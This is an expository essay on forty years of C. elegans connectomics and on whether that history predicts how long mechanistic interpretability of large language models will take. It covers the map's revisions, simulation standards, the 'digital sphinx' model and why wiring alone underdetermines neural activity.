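# What forty years of worm connectomics suggest about how long reverse-engineering neural networks will take

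## The worm's wiring diagram and the argument drawn from it

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about one millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, a group of biologists in Cambridge, England, published a nearly complete map of the connections between those neurons, the first such map for any animal. Such a map, which biologists now call a connectome, records which neurons connect to which and through how many contacts. Forty years later, nobody can use the map to predict everything the worm will do. Some people argue that if 302 neurons have occupied biologists for forty years, it may take decades to work out how frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, produce their behaviour.

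### Why Brenner chose the worm

The biologist Sydney Brenner had helped to discover how genes carry information before he turned to the nervous system. In a letter of June 1963, quoted in *Unraveling the mechanisms of synapse formation and axon regeneration*, he told the director of his laboratory that he would like to "tame a small metazoan organism", a small many-celled animal. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), he wanted an animal with workable genetics, some interesting behaviour, and a nervous system he could describe completely, down to each contact between neurons. The animal had to be tiny because these contacts are too small to see with a light microscope, and an electron microscope has a tiny field of view. The fruit fly, with some 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex, and slime moulds have no neurons at all.

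The first *C. elegans* that Brenner's microscopist, Nichol Thomson, cut up gave poor pictures because it was a dauer larva, a dormant form with an impenetrable skin. An adult gave a clear image. The worm also matures in three and a half days and lives on a dish of bacteria, and every individual has the same cells, so biologists can name each neuron and find it again in another animal. Brenner planned to breed mutants that behaved oddly and look for what had changed in their nervous systems, so he needed a map of the normal one. He did not expect the wiring alone to explain behaviour.

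### How the map was made

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Thin fibres grow out of it and may form contacts where they touch neighbouring cells. At a chemical synapse, signals travel one way: the sending neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, and the receiving cell becomes more or less active in response. At a gap junction, channels join two cells directly and let electric current pass between them. Researchers who map the wiring usually treat gap junctions as working in both directions. Chemical synapses onto muscle are called neuromuscular junctions. Sensory neurons respond to the surroundings, motor neurons drive the muscles, and interneurons connect the two.

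White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) describe how they traced the worm's wiring in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They hardened worms in resin and cut them crosswise into slices about 50 nanometres thick. Each fibre appears as a small outline in a photograph of a slice, and following a neuron means finding the same outline in slice after slice. Brenner had hoped that a computer would help, and John White, who joined him in 1969, built a tracing system around a room-sized machine with 64 kilobytes of memory, but it never worked well enough. White and a technician, Eileen Southgate, did most of the work by hand on about 8,000 paper prints, writing a coloured number on each outline and copying that number from print to print. When two numbered tracks turned out to be branches of one neuron, they rubbed out one set of numbers and replaced it with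 the other.

After labelling the fibres, the researchers traced each one through the stack of images again and listed its contacts. Each contact should have appeared in two lists, one for each partner, so they rechecked any that appeared in only one. The most common mistakes came from lapses of attention in long, featureless bundles, where they accidentally moved a label from one fibre to its neighbour. Emmons estimates that the whole effort took fifteen years.

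### What existed in 1986

White and colleagues assembled the 1986 map from several overlapping series of slices, taken from more than one worm. The head and the front of the body came from an old hermaphrodite (the self-fertilising sex), the tail from another series, and the stretch between from a male. They used a larva to check the head. They justified joining the pieces by matching neurons cell by cell where two series overlapped, and they saw no reason to expect sex differences in the part they took from the male. The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, came from a separate 1976 study.

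Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009; journal version 2011) found in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that the wiring diagram also lacked connection details for 58 motor neurons along the belly, and that nobody had documented the back of the worm around its middle. They recovered much of this from the Cambridge group's old micrographs and handwritten notes, and took new pictures of the original slices for the rest. They added or updated more than 3,000 contacts, but estimated that the result was still only about 90% complete, partly because gap junctions are hard to make out in such images.

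The next large revision came ten years later, when Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, mapped adults of both sexes and included the connections to muscles and other organs. Their corrections to the 1986 map include two neurons whose fibres the Cambridge group had crossed, a left-right pair it had switched, and three classes of interneuron it had labelled as motor neurons. They did not trace the full length of some nerves that run along the body, but sampled them in several animals. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *First Complete Wiring Diagram of an Animal's Nervous System* (2019) calls the newer map the first complete one, on the ground that the 1986 map skipped large portions of the body, though most accounts give that title to the 1986 map. By the stricter standard, the complete diagram is about seven years old,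 although most of it has been available for forty years.

All these maps describe a typical worm. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites, aged from hatching to adulthood, to see how much real worms differ from the typical one. The number of chemical synapses in the brain rose from about 1,300 at birth to about 8,000 in adulthood. About 43% of the connections between cells were not present in every animal. Most of these were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each in adults compared with 6.6 for the stable connections, so they made up only 16% of the synapses.

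### Why the counts differ

Popular accounts differ on how many synapses the worm has. Scientific American's *Worm Brains, Decoded like Never Before* gives approximately 5,000, which is the 1986 count of chemical synapses and excludes 2,000 neuromuscular junctions and 600 gap junctions. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* and Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System* both give 7,000 without explaining the figure. It equals the 1986 total of chemical synapses and neuromuscular junctions, but it is also close to the revised map's total of 7,283 chemical synapses and gap junctions. The second explanation fits the wording better because both articles describe connections between neurons.

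The number of contacts also differs from the number of connected pairs, because two neurons often share several contacts. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* gives both counts for the same data. In *celegansneural*, an entry in an online catalogue of networks, Peixoto lists another number for the version of the 1986 map that network scientists use.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
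| about 5,000 | chemical synapses, 1986 map | White and colleagues |
| 6,393 | chemical synapses, revised map, pharynx excluded | Varshney and colleagues |
| 890 | gap junctions, revised map, pharynx excluded | Varshney and colleagues |
| 2,194 | one-way links between neurons with at least one chemical synapse | *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* |
| 514 | pairs of neurons with at least one gap junction | *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* |
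| 2,359 | one-way links among 297 neurons, 1986 map | Peixoto |
| about 8,000 | chemical synapses in the adult brain alone, including those onto muscle | Witvliet and colleagues |

### What biologists first got out of it

The map soon helped explain simple reflexes. A worm moves backwards when something touches its head and forwards when something touches its tail. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston picked out likely touch-sensing neurons from their shape and position, killed them with a laser, and found that the worm no longer responded to a stroke from an eyebrow hair. Biologists call this deliberate removal of a part ablation. With the wiring diagram, they could then follow the path from the touch cells to the neurons that control movement in each direction. Most other behaviour depends on the nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibres in the head that is the nearest thing the worm has to a brain.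 Emmons writes that no clear circuits were apparent there. The neurons are so heavily interconnected that a path of a few steps leads from any one of them to nearly any other.

### Artificial networks and the attempt to read them

An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely modeled on nervous systems. It consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. A unit multiplies the values x₁, x₂, … xₙ of units in the previous layer by learned numbers w₁, w₂, … wₙ, adds up the results and another learned number b, and applies a fixed rule f, such as replacing negative values with zero. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The numbers w are called weights, and they set the strength of the connections between units. The values the units take while the network processes an input are called activations. They change with each input, while the weights normally stay fixed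 after training.

A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of weights in a large language model. It starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Engineers therefore know the procedure and can inspect every weight without knowing what the finished network does with them. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares this to growing a tomato plant. The gardener waters and weeds but still has no idea how the plant works.

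Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They look for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, one of the field's founders, likens this work to reverse-engineering an unknown program from its compiled form. He says researchers have understood some pieces of networks well enough to write the weights for them by hand, which he considers a very high standard.

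### The argument in premises

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate for a new case. The reference class is the set of past cases they judge comparable enough to use. The argument below uses the worm as the past case.

1. Biologists have had the complete wiring of *C. elegans* for forty years.
2. They still cannot predict the worm's behaviour from it.
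3. Reverse-engineering a frontier model, that is, working out from the finished model how its parts produce what it does, is the same kind of task on a far larger object.
4. The pace of past work is a guide to the pace of future work.

The conclusion is that reverse-engineering frontier models will probably take decades. Success here means predicting a model's behaviour from knowledge of its parts, as in the second premise. Forty years is the minimum estimate because the work on the worm is unfinished, and the size of the models is a reason to expect a longer timeline.

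The argument's second premise, that the worm's nervous system is still not fully understood, comes from worm biologists. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* that the circuits underlying behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are unknown. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) adds that even the newer recordings of the worm's neural activity provide too little data to model the whole animal. But researchers disagree about how much the map has explained. In the debate that gave Scientific American its headline, Anthony Movshon of New York University said that the connectome by itself "has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, replied that biologists had used the map to learn much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours.

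### Who compares brains with AI models

The popular version of the argument compares the mapped worm with working chatbots. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a 2025 essay by a former worm researcher, says that chatbots are already useful and may improve with more data, while nobody has built a program that works like a worm. The essay lists simulation projects going back to about 1997, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* also counts more than 25 years of attempts. This version covers the first two premises. It concerns neuroscience, measures success by a working simulation, and makes no forecast about interpreting AI models.

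The third premise has support from people who know both fields. *Model reduction as interpretability*, by a neuroscientist, holds that neuroscientists and AI safety researchers face the same problem of understanding a complex, inscrutable system with thousands of parameters that turns inputs into outputs. The paper is hopeful, and proposes using on AI a method that worked on models of cortical neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his field is trying to be the biology of AI. He also pointed out that researchers know exactly what a network does mathematically, and compared this to knowing all the activity and connections in a human brain without knowing what any of it means.

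Others use the comparison to argue that AI models should be the easier case. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* cites neuroscience's early successes. It presents a thought experiment about studying an AI with ten electrodes and 1960s technology, then gives the example of James Olds, who had no better means in 1953 when he began the experiments that located reward sites in rats' brains.

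Few of these writers turn the comparison into an estimate in years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a timeline for interpretability itself. He wrote in April 2025 that he was optimistic about an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

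## What counts as reverse-engineering a nervous system or a network

In the argument from the worm, success means prediction, but interpretability researchers mostly want to explain why a model behaves as it does. People use "reverse-engineering" for both, and for some easier achievements, so it helps to distinguish five things a researcher might have.

1. The map: which parts connect to which.
2. The parameters: the numbers that fix how each part and each connection behaves, such as how strongly and how quickly one neuron affects another.
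3. Reproduction: a running model that does what researchers have already seen the original do.
4. Prediction: a correct forecast of what the original will do when it meets a new stimulus, or when someone removes or alters one of its parts.
5. Explanation: an account of how the parts produce the behaviour, short and clear enough for a person to use.

They don't have to come in this order. Chalfie and Sulston explained much of the worm's touch reflex by mapping its wiring and killing individual neurons with a laser, when nobody had a working model of the worm.

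### How far the worm has got

Biologists have the map, apart from the gaps described earlier, but they lack most of the parameters. The most accurate way to measure them is patch clamping, in which a researcher places an electrode on a single neuron and records its electrical activity. According to Asterisk, researchers can in practice patch-clamp at most about three neurons at once. *DD010* (2026), the model-testing plan of the open-source worm simulation project OpenWorm, lists about seven of the worm's 128 neuron classes as having recordings detailed enough to check a simulated cell against.

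Modellers usually fill the gap by fitting, or adjusting the unknown numbers until the model's output matches recordings. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, warn that fitting to behaviour or ongoing neural activity alone cannot recover the true numbers, because many different settings produce the same behaviour. Experiments that interfere with neurons narrow down the numbers further. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* uses a model that follows the wiring diagram and fits it to recordings from worms in which researchers had switched on neurons with light.

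Some models reproduce parts of the worm's activity well, though none yet reproduces everything the worm does. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates a core group of premotor neurons, which pass commands to the motor neurons, and feeds them signals from more than a hundred other cells. The simulated activity closely resembles recordings, including the seemingly random switches between moving forwards and backwards.

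Prediction has succeeded only in narrow forms. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that predicts a worm's movements from a neural recording not used to fit it. But the prediction starts from measured neural activity, so it does not by itself show how the worm would react to something new. Each experiment also records only some of the neurons, so the model links each neuron to the worm's behaviour instead of to the other neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes another attempt, in which a team trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could forecast neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, without taking into account what the worm was sensing.

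As for explanation, biologists can explain several of the worm's reflexes and simple behaviours, but not the nervous system as a whole.

### The standards worm researchers set themselves

Haspel and colleagues use "reverse-engineering" to mean something close to prediction. They treat each neuron and muscle cell as a device that turns inputs into an output. The task is to work out that conversion for every cell, combine the results in a computer model, and connect it to a simulated body. To succeed, the model must behave as the worm does "under a range of conditions, stimuli, and perturbations". At a minimum it should crawl forwards and backwards, change speed, steer, turn, stop, feed, lay eggs, defecate, and carry out the fixed movements of mating. Hundreds of simulated worms should also differ from one another about as much as hundreds of real ones do. Haspel and colleagues leave out learning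 because it takes longer than the recordings they think feasible.

They call prediction "only the first step". A model that passed these tests would let researchers run experiments on a computer. They hope these experiments will make it possible to describe the worm's neural activity in terms such as memory and decision-making. On this account, explanation follows successful reverse-engineering rather than being part of it.

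Michael Skuhersky, one of Haspel's co-authors, gives his own standard in Asterisk. A simulated worm on a simulated dish should behave like a real one, including when it is poked or exposed to a flash of light, and its errors should not grow over time. The last condition is demanding because a model can predict the next second well and still drift into behaviour that no worm shows.

Skuhersky describes success in terms of the worm's behavior. Haspel and colleagues also require each simulated neuron to affect the others as the real one does, though the model need not copy the physics and chemistry within each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches the original's outputs, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style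 and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

OpenWorm has set numerical standards, several of which concern functional connectivity, or how the activity of one neuron relates to that of another in a living animal. It plans to compare the simulated and measured values by their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

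| What the model must match | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Electrical properties of single neurons | within 20% |
| Functional connectivity between neurons | correlation above 0.5 |
| The change in functional connectivity when worms cannot release neuropeptides, chemicals that carry signals without a wired contact | correlation above 0.3 |
| Movement: speed, length, frequency and size of the body's bends, and whether the worm crawls or swims | within 15% of the average real worm |
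| Interventions, such as killing a neuron or disabling a gene | direction of the effect right in at least 70% of cases |

The pass marks are loose because the animals vary. According to OpenWorm, healthy worms typically differ from one another by 15 to 25% in speed and in the shape of their bends, and two recording sessions on the same strain correlate at only 0.6 to 0.8. But a model could pass and still be wrong about a great deal. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation between pairs of neurons unexplained. If an intervention can only raise or lower a measure, guessing gets the direction right about half the time, so a model that is right 70% of the time does better than chance but is still far from reacting as the real worm would.

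OpenWorm's plan also misdescribes the data behind the functional connectivity test as correlations in the worm's spontaneous activity. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) collected the data for *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* by stimulating neurons in the head one at a time and recording how the others responded. Such responses can differ from correlations in spontaneous activity even in a perfect model, so OpenWorm would have to stimulate the neurons of its simulated worm in the same way to make the comparison fair.

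These numbers are targets, not results. The plan, dated February 2026, lists the programs that would run the tests as still to be created. It also treats the intervention test as advisory for now. OpenWorm wants that test because a model can produce the right movement for the wrong reasons, when one wrong number offsets another.

### The digital sphinx

A model published in 2026 shows that a simulation can look realistic even when its inner workings are very wrong. The company Eon Systems had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of that brain steering a virtual fly. *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, an article in The Transmitter, describes how Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues responded two weeks later with a virtual fly that had a worm's brain.

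Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, used an existing computer model of a fly's body with 148 sensors that report the angles of the legs and body and how these change. They fed the sensor readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in a random mixture, ignoring what each neuron normally responds to. The signals then passed through a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons. The researchers set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses in the connectome, used the sending neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether the connection excited or inhibited its target, and trained neither the input mixture nor the simulation.

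The only trained part was an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. This network compresses the activity of the motor neurons into 16 numbers and turns those into commands for the 42 simulated motors that move the legs. It was trained with deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score, in this case for matching the joint movements of real flies. The virtual fly learned to walk, with realistic joint angles and coordination between its legs.

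Brunton and colleagues call the result scientifically meaningless. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than the worm has neurons in total. They conclude that reinforcement learning can fit realistic behaviour even when the modelled biology is wrong, and that accurate models of a brain and a body are useless if the link between them is unrealistic. They think the connectome only supplied varied activity, and that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

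They did not test that last claim. In its assessment, published with the paper in August 2026, eLife rated *The digital sphinx* "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. One of the three reviewers wanted the researchers to swap in a random network, or shuffle the worm's connections, and see whether the fly still walked. The other two doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, and walking is rhythmic too, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm from the worm's circuits. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm to the fly's own steps, which reach the worm's neurons through the sensors. Shuffling the connections would help settle this.

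Whatever the result of the control, the sphinx shows that reproducing a behaviour is different from the other achievements. It contains a real map, uses crude guesses for parameters, and reproduces a behaviour in detail, yet it explains nothing about how flies walk. One reviewer asked whether the researchers could have told from the results if the model was any good, had they used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly. They would have to silence a neuron in the model and the same neuron in a real fly, then check that both changed in the same way, because watching the model walk would not be enough.

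Testing a model in new situations can also reveal that it is bad. In September 2026 people posted videos of a simulated fly brain playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that, according to the program's maker, it had learned a single track and could not play others.

### What is missing in a language model

The first four achievements take almost no work in a language model, so by the standards of Haspel and Skuhersky, the model is reverse-engineered as soon as its training ends. Its engineers have the map and every parameter. Anyone with the weights can copy the file and run it, and the copy should do what the original does if they also copy the random numbers the program uses to pick words. They can give it any input, or change any part of it and see what follows. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025)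 contrasts this with biological brains, whose history and inner workings nobody can measure, replicate and manipulate so precisely.

By the argument's definition, reverse-engineering succeeds when we can predict a model's behaviour from its parts, and a running copy already does that. Haspel and colleagues blame the slow progress on the worm on a lack of suitable measurements: "Data was the limiting factor all along." That obstacle hardly exists for someone who has a model's weights, so the failure to simulate the worm is weak evidence of how long interpretability will take. The fairer comparison is with the time biologists have needed to explain particular behaviours of the worm, where they have had more success.

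A perfect copy is not enough, because it gives one answer at a time, and only to inputs that somebody thinks of trying. Even if a model behaves well in a million tests, the tests alone do not show whether it would behave well in a situation unlike any of them. An explanation might, because it would identify what the good behaviour depends on. Interpretability researchers have many separate findings of this sort, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with little agreement on an overall framework.

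### Whether a short explanation has to exist

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raised the problem for artificial networks whose connections, activity, learning rule and whole training history are known. Even with all that information, it is unclear what it would mean to understand how such a network computes. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest an answer and then doubt that anyone can reach it. (Konrad Kording is also a co-author of Haspel's plan to simulate the worm.)

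Lillicrap and Kording contrast a network's code with its weights. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines, which other programmers can read and understand. The trained network's millions of weights are just as open to inspection, but nobody can explain how the network distinguishes cats from dogs except by pointing to all the arithmetic. They argue that a complete description is not enough for understanding, because people understand a system when they can describe it briefly. As a practical test, they suggest that someone who really understood a trained network could write a program that did the same job and needed no training.

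Some systems have a compact description and others may not. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, and despite a long history of instruction books, any short list of rules leaves out much of what a strong player needs. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress. When they wrote, researchers could not readily get a network that classifies everyday photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the shrunken versions.

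Lillicrap and Kording argue that this is because most of the information in a network comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song features red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a network that uses them has to store them. For the same reason, they reject a popular comparison with physics. A gas contains a vast number of atoms, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe it well because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each neuron, however, may be different and may carry traces of everything since the animal's birth.

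Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn, since those rules may be simple even if the finished brain is not. They leave open whether people will ever understand a trained network, though they are sure that would be far easier than understanding a human brain. They suggest that perhaps only a future AI could do it, or that it may be impossible, in which case someone should try to prove that it is.

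The objection is strong against anyone who hopes for a short account of everything a language model does, but weaker against more modest aims. An encyclopedia cannot be boiled down to a page either, but a reader can learn how it is organised and look up any entry. Similarly, the facts stored in a model may be impossible to compress while the machinery that stores and retrieves them is fairly simple. Networks do seem to learn some compact procedures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts to get new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens, as if it had replaced memorised answers with a rule. The best-known cases, however, are small networks that learn tasks such as arithmetic. If Olah is right that researchers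 can write the weights for some fragments of larger networks by hand, they have also passed Lillicrap and Kording's practical test for those fragments.

If Lillicrap and Kording are right, the worm should be easier to explain than a language model, even though it is much harder to measure. Worms inherit most of their wiring, and the stronger connections are largely the same in every animal, so there is less arbitrary detail to account for than in a language model, which gets nearly everything from its training text. Easy access to the weights would then speed up data collection without making the explanation shorter. And if no compact explanation of a whole model exists, it makes no sense to ask how many decades finding one will take. A forecast has to specify the behaviour to be explained and how good the explanation must be.

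## Why the wiring diagram does not determine what the worm's neurons do

Without the missing parameters, the worm's map is compatible with opposite results. A circuit of three neurons is enough to show why.

### Three neurons, one map, opposite responses

Suppose that neuron A connects directly to neuron B, and also to neuron C, which connects to B. Let x be how far a neuron's activity rises above or falls below its usual level, and let u be any push from outside, such as a flash of light aimed at that neuron. In a very simple model, each neuron adds up what it receives:

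- x_A = u_A
- x_C = x_A + u_C
- x_B = x_A + w·x_C + u_B

Both of A's connections have a weight of 1. The connection from C to B has weight w, which is positive if C excites B and negative if C inhibits it. If A gets a push of 1 and the others get none, A and C both rise by 1. B then changes by 1 + w, with the 1 coming directly from A and the w coming through C.

| Weight w from C to B | B's response to A |
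|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 |

Every row has the same anatomical wiring diagram. In the third row, B does not respond to A, even though a working synapse connects them, because the two routes cancel each other out.

For a larger network, the weights go into a matrix W, a square table with a row for each receiving neuron and a column for each sending neuron. The three equations then become one, x = Wx + u. Moving Wx to the left gives (I − W)x = u, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the inverse exists, the solution is

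x = (I − W)⁻¹u

The matrix (I − W)⁻¹ gives each neuron's response to a push on any neuron. If signals die away as they circulate, it equals I + W + W² + W³ + …, where W covers routes of one step, W² routes of two steps, and so on. A single weight can therefore affect the responses between many pairs of neurons, including pairs far from that connection.

A connectome shows which entries of W are zero, but it gives only a rough indication of the size of the others and even less information about their sign. Real neurons are also nonlinear, so the effect of one on another can depend on what the rest are doing.

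### What the map lacks

Modellers often use the chemical a neuron releases to guess whether its connections excite or inhibit other cells. *Neural Interactome*, which describes an interactive simulation of the worm's nervous system, treats synapses that use the neurotransmitter GABA as inhibitory and those that use glutamate or acetylcholine as excitatory. But the effect also depends on the receiving cell. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine onto OLL, which has a receptor that responds by letting chloride through, inhibiting the cell. When Randi and colleagues stimulated SAAD, OLL's activity fell, as biologists had expected from its genes. Predictions based on genes can also be wrong. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also signals with neuropeptides.

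Researchers usually estimate a connection's strength by counting its contacts. This estimate is crude because a contact does little if the receiving cell has few of the right receptors. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* notes that mice appear to have many silent synapses, which look normal but pass on no signal. Even a count of a neuron's partners is hard to interpret. A neuron with many outgoing connections may have a large influence because it reaches many cells, or a small one because each cell receives little of its output.

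The wiring diagram also doesn't show how each neuron behaves electrically. Most neurons in larger animals send spikes, brief electrical pulses of a standard size, and modellers have well-tested equations for them. Worm neurons mostly respond with voltages that rise and fall smoothly with their input. *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations* (Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz, 2013) notes that researchers had consistently failed to find classical sodium spikes in the worm. A few of its neurons do fire calcium spikes. A modeller therefore needs to know how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds to different inputs, which electron micrographs don't show.

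A worm's internal state can change all of these numbers while the wiring stays the same. If hunger changed w from −0.5 to −2 in the three-neuron circuit, A would excite B in a fed worm and inhibit it in a hungry one. Something similar seems to happen in real worms. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded neural activity and behaviour together and found neurons that change how they represent behaviour as the animal's state changes. *Learning dynamic representations of the functional connectome in neurobiological networks* concludes that researchers need a map of functional connectivity that changes over time.

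Worms can also learn within a one-minute trial, and some of their memories last up to a day, according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*. A researcher who averages many trials may therefore be averaging over a network that changed during the experiment.

Finally, worms differ in more than their wiring. Some roam more than others, and each has its own pattern of neural activity. Randi and colleagues found that the response of the same pair of neurons could vary in size, timing and sometimes even sign, both from trial to trial and from worm to worm.

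### Signals that travel without wires

Neurons also communicate through extrasynaptic signalling. They release chemicals that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with a matching receptor, whether or not a synapse connects the two. These chemicals include neuropeptides and monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used data on which neurons express which genes to map the possible monoamine connections and some of the possible neuropeptide connections.

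In 2023, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues published a much larger map of the neuropeptides in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations, 461 of which produced a response. They kept those that worked at low concentrations, which left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They then drew a link from one neuron to another if the first expressed the peptide gene, the second expressed the matching receptor gene, and the two were close enough.

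Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues used gene expression to judge how close two neurons must be for a peptide to pass between them. For example, only the ASG neurons make a peptide called CAPA-1, and their fibres run in one of the four layers of the nerve ring. Neurons in all four layers have its receptor, so the peptide presumably crosses between layers. The researchers concentrated on two versions of the map. One allows links only between neurons whose fibres share a bundle, and the other allows them anywhere within the same region of the body.

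The stricter version of the peptide map contains 34% of all possible links between neurons and the looser one 44%, compared with 2.5% for the map of synapses. Only about 5% of the neuron pairs linked in the stricter version also share a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses, have many incoming and outgoing peptide links.

These links are possible, but nobody has yet measured signals passing along them. A neuron may express a peptide's gene without releasing the peptide at a given moment, and the peptide may have little effect when it arrives. The density of the peptide map therefore suggests how much a synaptic map could miss, but measuring how much it does miss requires recordings of living worms.

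### Comparing the map with recordings

Biologists who recorded many of the worm's neurons at once long had trouble telling which neuron was which, so they could not easily compare the recordings with the wiring diagram. In 2021 a team led by Eviatar Yemini introduced a strain of worm whose neurons glow in different colours. Biologists can identify a neuron in this strain by its colour and position together.

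Yemini's team recorded neurons in the heads of 21 worms and the tails of 21 others while exposing them to salt and two attractive odours. They measured how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated, ignoring whether the correlation was positive or negative because the wiring diagram does not show signs. They then compared the strength of the correlation with the number of gap junctions and chemical synapses between the two neurons. In the head, gap junctions accounted for 2.8% of the variation in correlation between pairs, and chemical synapses for 0.5%. Each stimulus also produced its own pattern of correlations, although the pulses were less than a minute apart and the wiring can hardly have changed in between.

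According to The Transmitter, this finding divided neuroscientists. Some could not believe it, while others saw it as the ordinary difference between hardware and software. A separate team replicated the result the next year.

The result rules out only the simplest way of reading the wiring diagram. If the connection from C to B in the three-neuron circuit were removed, B and C would have no contact, but their activity would still be perfectly correlated because A drives both. Correlations reflect shared inputs and indirect routes, while contact counts describe direct connections, so the two could disagree even in an animal whose neurons communicated only through wired connections. Correlations also reveal little about neurons that are quiet during the recording.

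### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues avoided both problems by causing the activity themselves. They used worms whose neurons respond to light, and aimed a beam at one neuron at a time for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, moving to another every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. A microscope recorded the other neurons through a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises in an active cell. The 113 worms were awake but held still. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

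About 6% of these pairs (1,310) passed a strict test for a consistent response. The researchers also identified pairs that reliably showed no response, and left the rest undecided. Of the responses that passed, 11% were inhibitory. This is probably an underestimate, because a drop in a neuron's activity is visible only if the neuron was already active.

Two neurons were more likely to be functionally connected if a synapse joined them, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between them in the wiring diagram grew longer. But in many directly connected pairs, one neuron consistently failed to respond to the other. Some of those synapses may be weak or silent, and in other cases signals along two routes may cancel out, as in the third row of the table above.

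To predict neurons' responses from the map, Randi and colleagues simulated signals travelling along every route. They took the strengths of the connections from contact counts, the signs from gene expression, and the speed of each neuron's reactions from common assumptions. Pairs of neurons for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly. Across all pairs, however, the agreement was poor, with an R² below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measured responses helped, but the agreement remained poor.

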